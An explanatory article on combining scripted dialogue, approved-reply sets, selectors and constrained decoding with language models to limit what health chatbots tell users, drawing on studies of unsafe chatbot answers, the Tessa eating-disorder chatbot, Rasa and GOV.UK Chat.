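# Combining scripted dialogue and language models to limit what users are told in health and other high-stakes advice

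## Why health services limit what a language model can say

A hybrid advice system is a chatbot in which people fix some of the behaviour in advance and a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, produces the rest. The fixed part may be a script that sets the order and wording of the steps in a conversation, a list of approved replies, or a test that a message must pass before the user sees it. A guard is any mechanism that limits what reaches the user. Most of the published work is about health, but much of the reasoning also applies to legal or financial advice.

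Many people take their health questions straight to a general chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026 and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first among the year's health technology hazards. The general versions of these products have not been validated for healthcare use, according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026). A health service that wants the conversational ease of a chatbot without the risks has to decide what the model may do, and that depends on how the model works.

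### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A 200-word answer takes a few hundred rounds.

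Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the text so far is "If your inhaler isn't helping, you should" and that only three tokens can come next: "call" with a score of 2, "try" with 1 and "rest" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Roughly one user in eleven gets "rest", and the remainder of the answer tends to continue from it because every later token depends on the earlier ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability of "rest" to under 2%, so a few users would still get it.

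The same question can get different answers because a language model picks its continuation partly at random, unless the operator turns the random draw off. *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity*, by Devilee, Yu and colleagues, simplifies this by describing the model as selecting the most likely continuation each time. Even with the random draw off, a small change in the user's wording or an update to the model shifts the scores used to choose the continuation.

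In July 2026, for *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, then repeated them about ten days later in fresh conversations. Physicians compared each pair of answers and found differences that could change what a patient does in 9 pairs for ChatGPT, 16 for Gemini and 23 for Grok. In a few of those pairs, the two answers flatly contradicted each other. The researchers could not see the settings or the exact model version behind the consumer websites, so they do not attribute all the differences to random sampling. A pair also counted as consistent if both answers were unsafe in the same way, so a consistent answer was not necessarily a good one.

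Training adjusts a language model so that text resembling what people have written becomes probable, but nothing in the procedure checks a sentence against the facts. True statements are often probable as a result, but so are common mistakes and advice that guidelines have since dropped. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, point out that outdated medical information is more plentiful than the newest. A model can also produce an answer or a reference with no basis, which researchers call hallucination. This text reads as smoothly as the rest, so the quality of the writing is a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong. When Draelos and colleagues had physicians assess 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions, bad writing was the rarest fault they found.

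### Rule-based chatbots

The designers of a rule-based chatbot write its messages and the conditions for moving from one to the next, usually as a decision tree. For example, if the user picks "cough", the chatbot asks how long it has lasted, and if the answer is more than three weeks, it sends the message about seeing a doctor. Nothing is chosen at random, so the same input at the same point always produces the same output, and a clinician can read every message before launch. Nobody can check a generative chatbot's replies this way, because a language model composes them during the conversation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible sequences of 200 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to read.

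Predictability matters most where the order of steps is part of the treatment. Devilee and colleagues give the example of Competitive Memory Training, a therapy for low self-esteem with seven phases. Patients build up and strengthen a positive picture of themselves before the fifth phase, when they face situations that make them insecure while holding on to that picture. A chatbot that jumped to the fifth phase in the first week could sound supportive and still undo the treatment. Devilee and colleagues find that many digital mental health systems still run on scripts, and one reason is that rules can keep the steps in order.

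These systems handle ordinary typing badly. People misspell things, answer two questions at once, or bring up something the tree has no branch for. The system may then send a fallback reply, a prepared message such as "Sorry, I didn't understand that". Worse, it may match a stray word and follow the wrong branch without any sign of the error. Rule-based dialogue also feels stiff, especially to young people who are used to software that sounds more natural.

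### What makes advice high-stakes

Suppose someone using an asthma support chatbot at night types "blue inhaler isn't doing much, can't really sleep". In Britain and many other countries, the blue inhaler is the quick-relief one, and if it has stopped working, the user may be at the start of a serious attack. A script with one branch for "can't breathe" and another for "sleep" might match "sleep" and send tips for a restful night. An unrestricted language model might write a kind, readable paragraph about inhaler technique and extra pillows, but leave the advice to get urgent help until the last line or leave it out.

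Advice is high-stakes when a mistake can cause serious harm, the user cannot easily check the advice, and some users are in danger when they write. The asthma message meets all three conditions.

Clinicians call it under-triage when advice points a patient to less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage when it points to more. Under-triage is the more serious error because it can delay treatment that would have saved a life, while over-triage mostly wastes appointments and causes worry. However, Xiao and colleagues point out that a model that refers most patients to emergency care looks safe but is of little use to anyone.

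People who ask a chatbot about asthma may be unable to tell good advice from bad, since those who can have less need to ask. Draelos and colleagues note that patients may not discover that an answer was dangerous until they have acted on it. A doctor who answers the same question by message usually has the patient's record open and has met the patient before. No clinician reviews a chatbot's reply before the user reads it, and at night the user may have nobody else to ask.

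### What studies of unrestricted chatbots have found

Companies train their commercial chatbots to avoid some harmful answers and add safeguards, such as the suicide-helpline banner in ChatGPT Health. But none of the products in the following studies used a health service's script or list of approved replies.

Draelos and colleagues collected answers from the public websites of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3 between September and December 2024. They used 222 short questions like those people type into a search engine. Physicians judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's unsafe, with the other two models in between. Several answers suggested giving water to babies, which can kill a young infant. When asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o gave advice that relied on the object being a penny, but a parent may be mistaken, and a button battery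 needs emergency removal. The most common fault was answering without first asking the patient any questions. Only one physician assessed each answer, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, and newer models have since replaced all four.

The July 2026 tests by Xiao and colleagues are the more current guide. Two respiratory physicians marked the answers, and a third settled the important disagreements. In the first round, they found major safety errors (mistakes that could plausibly lead a patient into serious harm) in 3.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 6.0% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 10.0% of Grok 4.1's. On the 50 questions that called for emergency care, 4, 7 and 11 answers, respectively, had such errors. The researchers made a third of their questions emergencies, so the overall rates don't estimate everyday risk. The rates also can't show whether chatbots have improved since 2024,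 because the questions and definitions of harm differ.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 short patient cases, each run in 16 variants. One case, close to the invented message, was a 36-year-old man with asthma who was wheezing and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The physicians on the team classed it as an emergency. ChatGPT Health told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 15 of the 16 runs that gave only symptoms, and in 13 of the 16 that added measurements such as his oxygen level. Across the emergency cases, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses, 28 of them for this man. It under-triaged none in a further 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

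The 52% figure is less reliable than it sounds. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is based on four versions of two illnesses, and that the test required a single letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. The researchers ran the same cases through six other models, but not through ChatGPT Health itself. In the original format, 17% of responses to the emergency cases recommended something less urgent than going to the emergency department immediately. That share rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, but was 21% when the same rewritten messages required a one-letter answer. Every prose answer counted as a miss still recommended care the same day, often with instructions to go to hospital if some sign appeared.

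The asthma case with symptoms only was the exception. Most responses to it recommended care below the emergency level in every format, but the physician who audited the study did not agree that it had to be an emergency, so the case for calling the models wrong is weaker. This does little to reassure a health service, which has to give one consistent instruction to users whose inhaler has stopped helping and cannot let it vary with how the model interprets the symptoms.

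These questions were all staged. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 real health conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About one in five contained at least one high-risk answer. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, judged the answers instead of a clinician, so the figure is an estimate of risk and does not measure how many people were harmed. The rate rose as OpenAI released newer models, from GPT-3.5 through to GPT-5.1, in all four countries, but the reasons cannot be isolated from the data.

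The researchers also found that the risk of an answer depends on who is asking. For conversations where the user had earlier revealed something relevant, such as a chronic illness or an operation, they had the judge score the answers again with that history in view. About a quarter of the conversations it had first rated safe now came out as high-risk. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, since heavy lifting is fine for most healthy adults but a bad idea for some people who have had surgery. Approving replies in advance does not solve this problem, because the clinician who approves a sentence about exercise does not know whether the user who receives it will have a condition, such as a hernia, that makes the advice unsafe.

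### Where a designer can put a limit

The quickest way to restrain a model is to put instructions in the prompt, the text that the operator places ahead of the user's message, such as to discuss only asthma or always mention emergency care. Devilee and colleagues argue that such instructions influence a model but do not guarantee that it will comply. This follows from the probability formula, because an instruction is more text for the model to condition on. It raises some tokens' scores and lowers others but does not rule any token out, and its effect can weaken as the conversation grows longer. They prefer to keep the treatment plan outside the model, in ordinary software that controls which step is active and what may happen in it. Their position paper is not backed by a trial, but the technical point about prompts does not depend on one.

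Such software can act at four points. First, an input check tests the user's message before the model receives it. For the asthma message, the check could reply with a prepared emergency instruction before the model is involved. Second, a component called a selector picks the next step of a script or an entry from a fixed answer set, which is a finite list of approved replies. Third, constrained decoding restricts which words the model can produce by giving zero probability to any token that would break a stated rule about the output's form. Fourth, an output check or a clinician examines the finished reply and can hold it back.

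A service can use several of these methods together, but each requires its designers to foresee something different. An input check catches the asthma message only if its designers included a blue inhaler that "isn't doing much" among the signs of an attack. An output check has to detect that a pleasant paragraph about pillows is the wrong reply to that message.

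## Scripts and fixed sets of approved replies

The strictest limit on a language model is to stop it from writing to users. People write every reply before launch, and the software only chooses which one to send. Rule-based chatbots have always worked like this. Some newer systems keep the prepared replies but use a language model to choose among them, since it handles the way people type better than rules do.

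### What the design guarantees

Let A be the finite set of approved replies. Let H be the set of all possible conversations up to the point where the system has to answer, including the user's latest message. The selector is a function s that takes any conversation h in H and returns one member of A:

s: H → A

The guarantee follows from the definition, because s(h) belongs to A for every h in H. It holds even if the user types nonsense, writes in another language or tries to trick the system, and however badly the selector chooses. If A contains no sentence about giving water to babies, no parent will receive one. The set A must also include a fallback reply, because the selector has to return something when no other reply fits the message.

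A is small enough for people to read. A clinician who spends two minutes on each of 300 replies finishes in ten hours.

A script also controls the order of replies. At step q of the conversation plan, the selector can choose only from A_q, a smaller set of replies that suit that step. In Competitive Memory Training, the seven-phase therapy for low self-esteem, A_q would exclude the replies that open the fifth phase during the first four, so a patient could not reach them early as long as the software tracked the current step correctly.

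Many approved replies contain blanks, such as the user's name. If a blank is filled from a fixed list, such as the days of the week, A is still finite and a clinician can still read all of it. If the blank is filled with whatever the user typed, the clinician has approved only the words around it. With the reply "Well done for choosing [goal]!", for example, the system would congratulate a user on any goal.

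### From approved replies to safe replies

It is tempting to conclude that a system like this cannot hurt anyone. The argument goes:

1. Every reply the system sends is an approved reply.
2. An approved reply is harmless.
3. So no reply the system sends is harmful.

A fixed set guarantees that users receive only approved replies, but whether a reply is harmless also depends on the message it answers. "Well done, keep going!" is fine after "I walked for ten minutes today" but dangerous after "I've stopped taking my tablets".

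The harm a reply can do depends on the conversation before it. A clinician who approves a reply has judged that harm acceptable for the conversations that came to mind while reading it. The argument that approved replies are safe requires the harm to be acceptable after every possible conversation, which nobody can check because users can type anything.

One way to repair the argument is to claim only that an approved reply is harmless after the kinds of messages its writers had in mind. The conclusion then also requires that the selector send each reply only after messages of that kind. The definition of s does not ensure this. It depends on how well the software interprets users' messages, which only testing can show.

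Another fix is to allow only replies that would be harmless after any message. Very few replies qualify, because some users are in danger when they write, and even a kind reply harms them if it doesn't direct them to urgent help. Every reply would therefore need an emergency instruction, and users who saw it under each message about booking appointments would soon stop reading it.

### Approved praise in the Tessa study

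*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail where the approved replies of Tessa, a scripted chatbot, went wrong. The programme was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder, and had eight conversations on subjects such as healthy eating, exercise and critical comments. X2AI, a mental health chatbot company, supplied the software. The researchers wrote the conversations and wanted the replies to sound warm and encouraging.

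Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent the chatbot Tessa 52,129 comments. Of these people, 210 came through a screening survey and 2,199 through social media recruitment. Seven of the researchers, a mix of mental health professionals and supervised psychology students, divided up the transcripts, which also included about 105,000 messages from Tessa. Without a scoring rubric, each reviewer flagged whatever seemed worth discussing, and the whole group then worked out a fix. Each reviewer read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month in two hours at most, an average of less than two seconds per line.

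The most common problem was that Tessa could not understand or respond properly to answers the researchers had not anticipated. Tessa asked one user to name a few things that made her feel good about herself. The user wrote, "I hate my appearance, my personality sucks, my family does not like me", and added that she had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Tessa also asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa gave its prepared reply, calling it "awesome" that she could recall feeling confident and promising to help her feel this good more often.

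Anyone reading these replies in a list would probably have approved them, because each one suits the answer users were expected to give. The second exchange is more dangerous because the user had linked feeling good with being underweight, and a programme meant to prevent eating disorders told her it would help her get that feeling back.

Some of the mismatches were harder to spot. When Tessa explained how to recognise fullness, one user asked whether to eat when hungry or to have three meals and two snacks a day, "Because those aren't the same". Tessa sent the next item in the script, a chart for rating hunger. A reviewer reading quickly could mistake this for an answer because the chart was on the right subject, but it did not tell the user when to eat.

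According to the design study, the prompt about good qualities in the first exchange had one standard reply, so a chatbot with no AI would have sent the same sentence. The researchers turned to tone detection to fix the problem. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue that Tessa was not truly rule-based because it also used a proprietary AI algorithm to detect the tone of users' answers, and they cite its inappropriate replies as evidence. The design study does not support that reading of the first exchange. Their commentary appeared after news reports that a public version of Tessa had encouraged weight loss, but that was a separate failure because the advice came from outside the script.

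### What neutral wording costs

Chan and colleagues replaced most of the general praise, such as "Great!" and "Wonderful!", with more neutral statements. In an exchange about healthy eating, Tessa asked for a small goal to work on before the next conversation, and a user wrote, "Don't eat". Tessa originally told her to pat herself on the back. The revised reply, "Thanks for taking the time to think about this", no longer praises the goal, but the researchers acknowledge that it leaves the problem unaddressed. A human moderator would have asked what she meant.

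Neutral wording also takes away some of the encouragement, since a user who sets a sensible goal now gets the same polite thanks as one who plans to stop eating. Providing encouragement was one reason the researchers built a chatbot. Support from a human moderator had improved results in earlier work on the web-based programme that Tessa grew out of, and they hoped automatic replies could provide some of that support cheaply.

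Their other remedy was to write separate replies for positive, negative and uncertain answers and use the tone detector to choose between them. A user who could think of nothing good about herself would now read, "Sometimes it is difficult to remember the good qualities that you possess", along with a suggestion to think about what someone close to her might say. This reply is much better, but users only get it if the detector classifies the tone correctly. When Tessa asked users whether they would post an unretouched photo of themselves, the software classified "No, sorry" as a yes and sent "Great!", even though the script had a suitable reply for people who did not feel ready.

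Tone is also a poor guide to danger. "When I was underweight and could see my bones" describes a happy memory, as the prompt requested, so even a detector that worked perfectly could classify it as positive and trigger praise. To catch it, the designers would have to foresee this answer, write a reply for it and find a way to recognise it.

From 10 March 2020, with many of the changes in place, the researchers reviewed 26,305 lines of user comments, about half the total, and found only a few minor errors that did not harm users' experience. This is encouraging, but the reviewers had written the replies they were judging, still had no rubric, and did not measure how far they agreed with each other. The researchers also published no error rate for the earlier comments for comparison. The reviewers were looking mainly for replies that would frustrate users or drive them away, and a reply that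 politely thanked a user for a plan not to eat might do neither. Chan and colleagues say they do not know whether the changes helped users or made the programme more effective.

Even if the reviewers missed nothing, a sample of this size cannot rule out rare harmful replies. If no harmful reply appears in n independent messages, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 26,305 messages, that is roughly 1 in 8,800, or about 11 a month for a service that answers 100,000 messages a month. Messages from the same user are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

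### How selectors choose

A fixed answer set can fail because it has no suitable reply, as with "Don't eat", or because the selector misses a suitable reply in the set, as with "No, sorry". Writing more replies helps fill gaps in the set but also gives the selector more wrong replies to choose from. How much this increases errors depends on the kind of selector.

In button-based chatbots, users select from fixed options. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that lets users choose topics and short exercises from menus. A script with 50 steps and four buttons per step has only 200 combinations of step and button, so a clinician can read them all and judge each reply in context, which is impossible when users type freely. However, a button press gives very little information about the user, and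 someone whose problem is not on the menu has to pick the nearest option or give up.

Keyword rules look for particular words or phrases in what the user types. They work well for text with a fixed form. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, the British government's chatbot of the same name rejects messages that contain phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers by matching their patterns. Keyword rules work less well on ordinary sentences. A Tessa user wrote that she would remind herself "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations", and the words "hurting myself" set off the crisis module, which asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, got caught in a loop, wrote "I broke the bot" and never came back. The researchers switched off keywords that the programme did not need but kept the crisis ones, accepting that these would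 sometimes be triggered by mistake.

An intent classifier is a program trained on example messages to sort new ones into a fixed list of purposes, or intents, such as "book appointment". For each intent k, it estimates the probability P(k | m) that the message m has that intent, and it usually picks the most probable one. A rule then connects that intent to a reply or a script. Because the classifier was trained on many phrasings, it can often recognise a phrasing that nobody wrote a rule for.

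JEM matches typed messages to intents. A message such as "I wish I was dead" triggers a prepared reply with contact details for crisis services, which takes priority over everything else. When nothing matches, JEM replies "I'm just a simple bot", suggests using the buttons and gives the crisis contacts again. Users therefore see the emergency information when JEM can't match their message, but not after every message. Users reported no adverse events in the first six months in either country. However, they were anonymous and nobody monitored the conversations, so Sharp and colleagues could have learned of harm only if a user reported it.

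Researchers at Rasa, a chatbot software company that sold intent-based systems for years, describe the weaknesses of that approach in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024). Designers define intents around what the system can do, but users describe what has happened to them. A bank may have one intent for blocking a card and another for replacing it, and a customer who types "I lost my wallet" could want either or both. Most intent classifiers also ignore the rest of the conversation, so "yes" gets the same label whatever the question was. Once there are several hundred intents, even the developers struggle to remember them all, and adding one can break others that used to work.

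Similarity search avoids a fixed list of intents. A model called an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The software compares the user's message u with a stored description v of each reply, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It then picks the reply with the highest value. But a reply can be close in subject to a user's message and still be unsuitable. "My inhaler has stopped helping" and "my inhaler has started helping" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model may place them close together, but the first user may need an ambulance. When an assistant has too many scripts to fit in a prompt, Bocklisch and colleagues use similarity search for the easier task of shortlisting about 20, and a language model picks from those. In their experiments the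 right script was always on the shortlist, though they warn that this isn't guaranteed.

A language model can also choose the reply by itself. Its prompt contains the conversation, a list of the approved replies, each with a label such as R17, and an instruction to return only a label. Ordinary code looks up the label and sends the stored text, so the user never sees anything the model wrote. If the model returns a label that does not exist, or a paragraph of advice, the code discards it and sends the fallback reply. A designer can also use constrained decoding to prevent the model from producing anything except a valid label. With either method, every reply the user receives still belongs to A, although the model may choose R17 today and R4 tomorrow for the same message.

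### Rasa and GOV.UK Chat

Rasa's newer system works much like this, except that the model picks steps in a script. Developers write a script for each task, which Rasa calls a flow, and the sentences that go with it. When a user sends a message, a language model reads the conversation so far and the descriptions of the flows, then produces a few short commands from a fixed set of types. StartFlow begins a script, SetSlot records a piece of information, Clarify prompts the user to choose between scripts, and HumanHandoff passes the conversation to a person. Code then checks the commands and runs the script until it needs more input from the user.

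For "I want to transfer $55 to John", the model outputs a command to start the money-transfer flow and two more that record the amount and the name. Because the model has the whole conversation, it can handle replies that an intent classifier would fail on. If a user is asked whether they are flying economy and answers "sadly", the system records a yes. If someone types only "card", the model can return a Clarify command, and the system asks the user whether to freeze, unfreeze or cancel the card.

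Bocklisch and colleagues compared the two approaches on 71 test conversations with a banking assistant. The version with a language model, GPT-4, passed 68 of them, and the version with an intent classifier passed 34. However, Rasa's own team built both versions, using the test conversations as a guide. The conversations also covered different behaviours, such as changing one's mind or interrupting a task, but did not test different ways of wording the same thing, which matter at least as much for a health service.

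They also say that the design stops a malicious user from overriding the script, because the model can start flows and fill in information but cannot rewrite or delete what the developers wrote. This is true of the script's contents, but the model can still start the wrong flow if a message is misleading or if it misinterprets an honest one.

Some optional parts of the system show users generated text. In one, a language model rewords the prepared replies to fit the conversation. For example, "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" might become a sentence about adding users to a card. The researchers warn that rewording may change the meaning. A reworded sentence about when to call an ambulance might be clearer than the original, but it might also say "soon" instead of "now". Another option lets a model write answers from a knowledge base. A developer who turns on either option can no longer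 say that every reply belongs to A.

GOV.UK Chat uses a selector more loosely. The chatbot answers questions about matters such as tax, benefits and visas, and a language model writes its answers from published government guidance. The model first sorts each message into categories such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it then picks a way of responding "from a predefined set". People have therefore fixed the kinds of response, but the published descriptions do not establish that they wrote the replies word for word. A request for personal advice will get a certain kind of response, but the model may still write the exact sentences.

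The official record explains how the team tests the sorting. Staff collect questions, label each with the correct category and measure precision and recall. For a given category, precision is the share of messages sent there that belong there, and recall is the share of messages belonging there that the selector sends there:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP counts the messages correctly put in the category, FP those wrongly put in it, and FN those wrongly left out. In a health chatbot, recall for emergencies matters most, since each false negative means a person in danger gets a routine reply. An average over all categories can hide low recall for emergencies. If 1 message in 100 is an emergency, a selector that misses every emergency can still be right 99% of the time.

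The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people in public trials got no answer because they phrased their questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence. The team added clarifying questions for ambiguous messages, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The service's policy is that a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one. That is sensible for tax, where the user can look up the page or call the department, but someone having an asthma attack may not have time to rephrase a question.

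### The asthma message

Suppose an asthma service has five approved replies, each written with a particular situation in mind.

| Label | Approved reply | Intended situation |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Call an ambulance now, with instructions while waiting | The quick-relief inhaler isn't helping, or breathing is difficult |
| R2 | A guide to inhaler technique | A new user is unsure how to use the inhaler |
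| R3 | Tips for a restful night | Worry or habits are disturbing sleep |
| R4 | How to book an asthma review | A routine check-up is due |
| R5 | "Sorry, I didn't understand that" | Anything else |

The user types "blue inhaler isn't doing much, can't really sleep". The set includes R1, the reply this user may need, so whether the user receives it depends on the selector.

If the service offered only buttons, the user might well press "Sleep", because they are trying to sleep. An emergency rule that looks for the keywords "can't breathe" or "not working" would miss the user's message, which contains neither. "Inhaler" and "sleep" both match other rules, so the user gets R2 or R3, depending on which rule the designers put first. The designers could add "isn't doing much" to the emergency list, but the list would still miss other wordings, such as "puffer's useless tonight".

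An intent classifier might give R2 a probability of 45%, R3 30%, R1 20% and the others 5% between them (these numbers are invented). If it picks the most probable intent, the user gets a lesson in technique. This is a poor way to choose when some mistakes are far worse than others. Let p be the probability of an emergency, U the cost of missing one and O the cost of an unnecessary ambulance call. Sending R1 has the lower expected cost when

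p > O / (O + U)

If missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless call, R1 is the right choice whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. Under this rule the user gets R1, even though the classifier and its probabilities haven't changed. Everyone else whose message scores above 5% also gets R1, and most of them might be well. The rule also relies on the 20% being about right, which is hard to know for a phrase that wasn't in the classifier's training data.

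A language model has the best chance of connecting a blue inhaler with quick relief and recognising why it matters that the inhaler "isn't doing much". But limiting its output to a label does not improve its judgement. The models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues restricted to a single letter were in effect selectors, and most still rated the asthma case below an emergency when given only the man's symptoms. A model that rated the case as needing only a doctor's appointment would return R4, and the user would receive an approved paragraph about booking a review when he needed emergency care.

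With a script, the model only has to start a short breathing check whenever a message mentions an inhaler that may not be helping. The script then shows a fixed question, "Is it harder to breathe than usual right now?", and two buttons. A yes leads to R1. The script ensures that the question comes before the advice, whereas unrestricted chatbots often give advice without asking first. But the question delays a user in trouble, and a person fighting for breath may not answer it. The designers can put the ambulance instruction above the question so that the user reads it before choosing a button.

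## Constrained decoding and the words a model can produce

When a language model acts as a selector, ordinary code can discard any output that is not a valid label. Constrained decoding prevents such output by blocking forbidden tokens during generation. A designer can use it to limit the model to a list of labels, the full text of the approved replies, or a form with fixed fields. Any output then follows the rule, but the blocking also changes how often the model produces each permitted text.

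### Token masking

The usual way to block tokens is called token masking. Software running alongside the model keeps track of the rule and works through these steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far.
2. The software finds the allowed tokens, which are those that leave at least one valid ending within reach.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
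4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It draws a token, adds it to the text and goes back to step 1, until the text is complete.

Let h be the text so far, p(t | h) the model's probability for token t, and α(h) the total probability of the allowed tokens. The new probability of an allowed token is

p'(t | h) = p(t | h) / α(h)

and every other token gets zero. In the earlier example, "If your inhaler isn't helping, you should" continued with "call" at 67%, "try" at 24% and "rest" at 9%. If the rule forbids "rest", α is about 0.91, and dividing by it raises "call" to just under three-quarters and "try" to just over a quarter. Lowering the temperature only made "rest" rare, whereas masking makes it impossible, whatever the user types. The user's message still affects which of the allowed tokens is most probable.

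Masking requires access to the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that OpenAI's service did not reveal them, so developers could mask only models they ran themselves. Some model providers now apply the mask on their own servers. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested four commercial models in *The Format Tax*. The two that were not OpenAI's offered masking only for JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data as named fields.

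### Lists, patterns and nested formats

Most of the engineering goes into step 2, and the right tool depends on the kind of rule.

The software builds a prefix tree from the list of approved replies, in which replies with the same opening share a branch until they differ. Suppose the only two replies that begin with "Call" are "Call an ambulance now" and "Call your surgery to book a review". After the model produces "Call", the mask allows only "an" and "your". If the model then produces "an", the mask allows only one token at each later step, until the reply ends at the tip of the branch.

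A list becomes impractical when part of a reply varies in a regular way, like the time in "Your review is at 14:30". A short pattern can describe every valid time, and the software converts the pattern into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for which character leads from one state to another. After a first digit of 2, the automaton is in a state that accepts only 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the model cannot produce 25:00.

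Some formats are nested. An asthma action plan might say what to do if breathing gets harder, and within that, what to do if the inhaler helps and if it doesn't. A context-free grammar describes such a plan with a rule that refers to itself:

plan → advice, or (if sign then plan else plan)

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot track an unlimited number of open brackets. The software therefore adds a stack, a running list of what is still open, and allows a closing bracket only when it matches the latest entry. Computer scientists call this combination a pushdown automaton. JSON needs one too, because its fields can contain other fields.

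A model's tokens do not always match the parts of a rule. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, give the example of a single token that contains an opening round bracket, which belongs to one part of the program, and an opening curly bracket, which belongs to the next. Their software accepts a token that crosses the boundary, then requires the next part to begin with the leftover characters.

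In practice, masking does not guarantee valid output. A model can still reach its length limit before the closing bracket and leave the output incomplete. Masking software may also not support every rule. In tests for *STAGE* (2026), a common masking program could not handle 53 of 851 JSON formats. Lee and colleagues found that masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. A service still has to confirm that each output is complete before using it.

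### How masking distorts the choice

Suppose the asthma service makes the model generate one of three approved replies token by token, and the user has written that the blue inhaler isn't doing much. The model's first token is "Take" with probability 0.50, "Call" with 0.30 or "Sorry" with 0.20 (these numbers are invented).

The approved reply that starts with "Take" is "Take a look at our guide to inhaler technique". Without constraints, the model usually continues with something like "two more puffs", and the probability that it continues with the approved wording is only 0.02. After "Call", the probability that it continues with "an ambulance now" is 0.90. After "Sorry", it writes "I didn't understand that" half the time and otherwise writes something else, such as "to hear that".

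| First word | Probability of first word | Probability of approved continuation | Whole reply without a mask | With token masking | Model's own probabilities, approved replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1% | 50% | 2.6% |
| Call | 0.30 | 0.90 | 27% | 30% | 71.1% |
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.50 | 10% | 20% | 26.3% |

Without a mask, the model produces one of the three approved replies 38% of the time. Dividing each reply's probability by 0.38 gives the last column, which shows how likely each reply is when the model produces an approved one. The ambulance reply is by far the most likely.

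Token masking instead sends the inhaler guide to half the users. All three first words are allowed, so the first mask changes nothing, and the software draws "Take" half the time. After that, the mask permits only the approved wording, so the model has to finish a sentence it would rarely have written, and the poor fit shows up too late for the software to choose a different first word.

The mask takes account of whether a valid ending exists but ignores how probable that ending is. For a whole reply y of n tokens, the masked probability is

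p'(y) = p(y) / (α(h₁) × α(h₂) × … × α(hₙ))

where h₁ to hₙ are the successive stages of the text. The less probable the forced words are, the more the division inflates the reply. Here it multiplies the ambulance reply by 1.1, the apology by 2 and the inhaler guide by 50.

Turning off the random draw makes this case worse. The software then always takes the most probable allowed token, so every user who sends this message gets the inhaler guide.

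### Restoring the model's own probabilities

The simplest remedy is to let the model write freely, discard any reply that is not on the list and try again. The accepted replies occur in exactly the proportions shown in the last column. In the example, this takes 2.6 attempts on average (1 divided by 0.38). However, a realistic list contains whole paragraphs written by clinicians, and a model will almost never reproduce one word for word, so the software might never finish.

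A more direct remedy is to weight each token by its chance of leading to a valid ending. Let v(h) be the probability that the model, writing freely from h, ends up with an approved reply. The corrected probability of a token is

p*(t | h) = p(t | h) × v(h, t) / v(h)

where v(h, t) is the same chance once token t has been added. For "Take", this gives 0.50 × 0.02 / 0.38, or 2.6%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the formula reproduces the model's restricted probabilities exactly. The trouble is computing v, because under a grammar there can be far too many possible continuations to add up.

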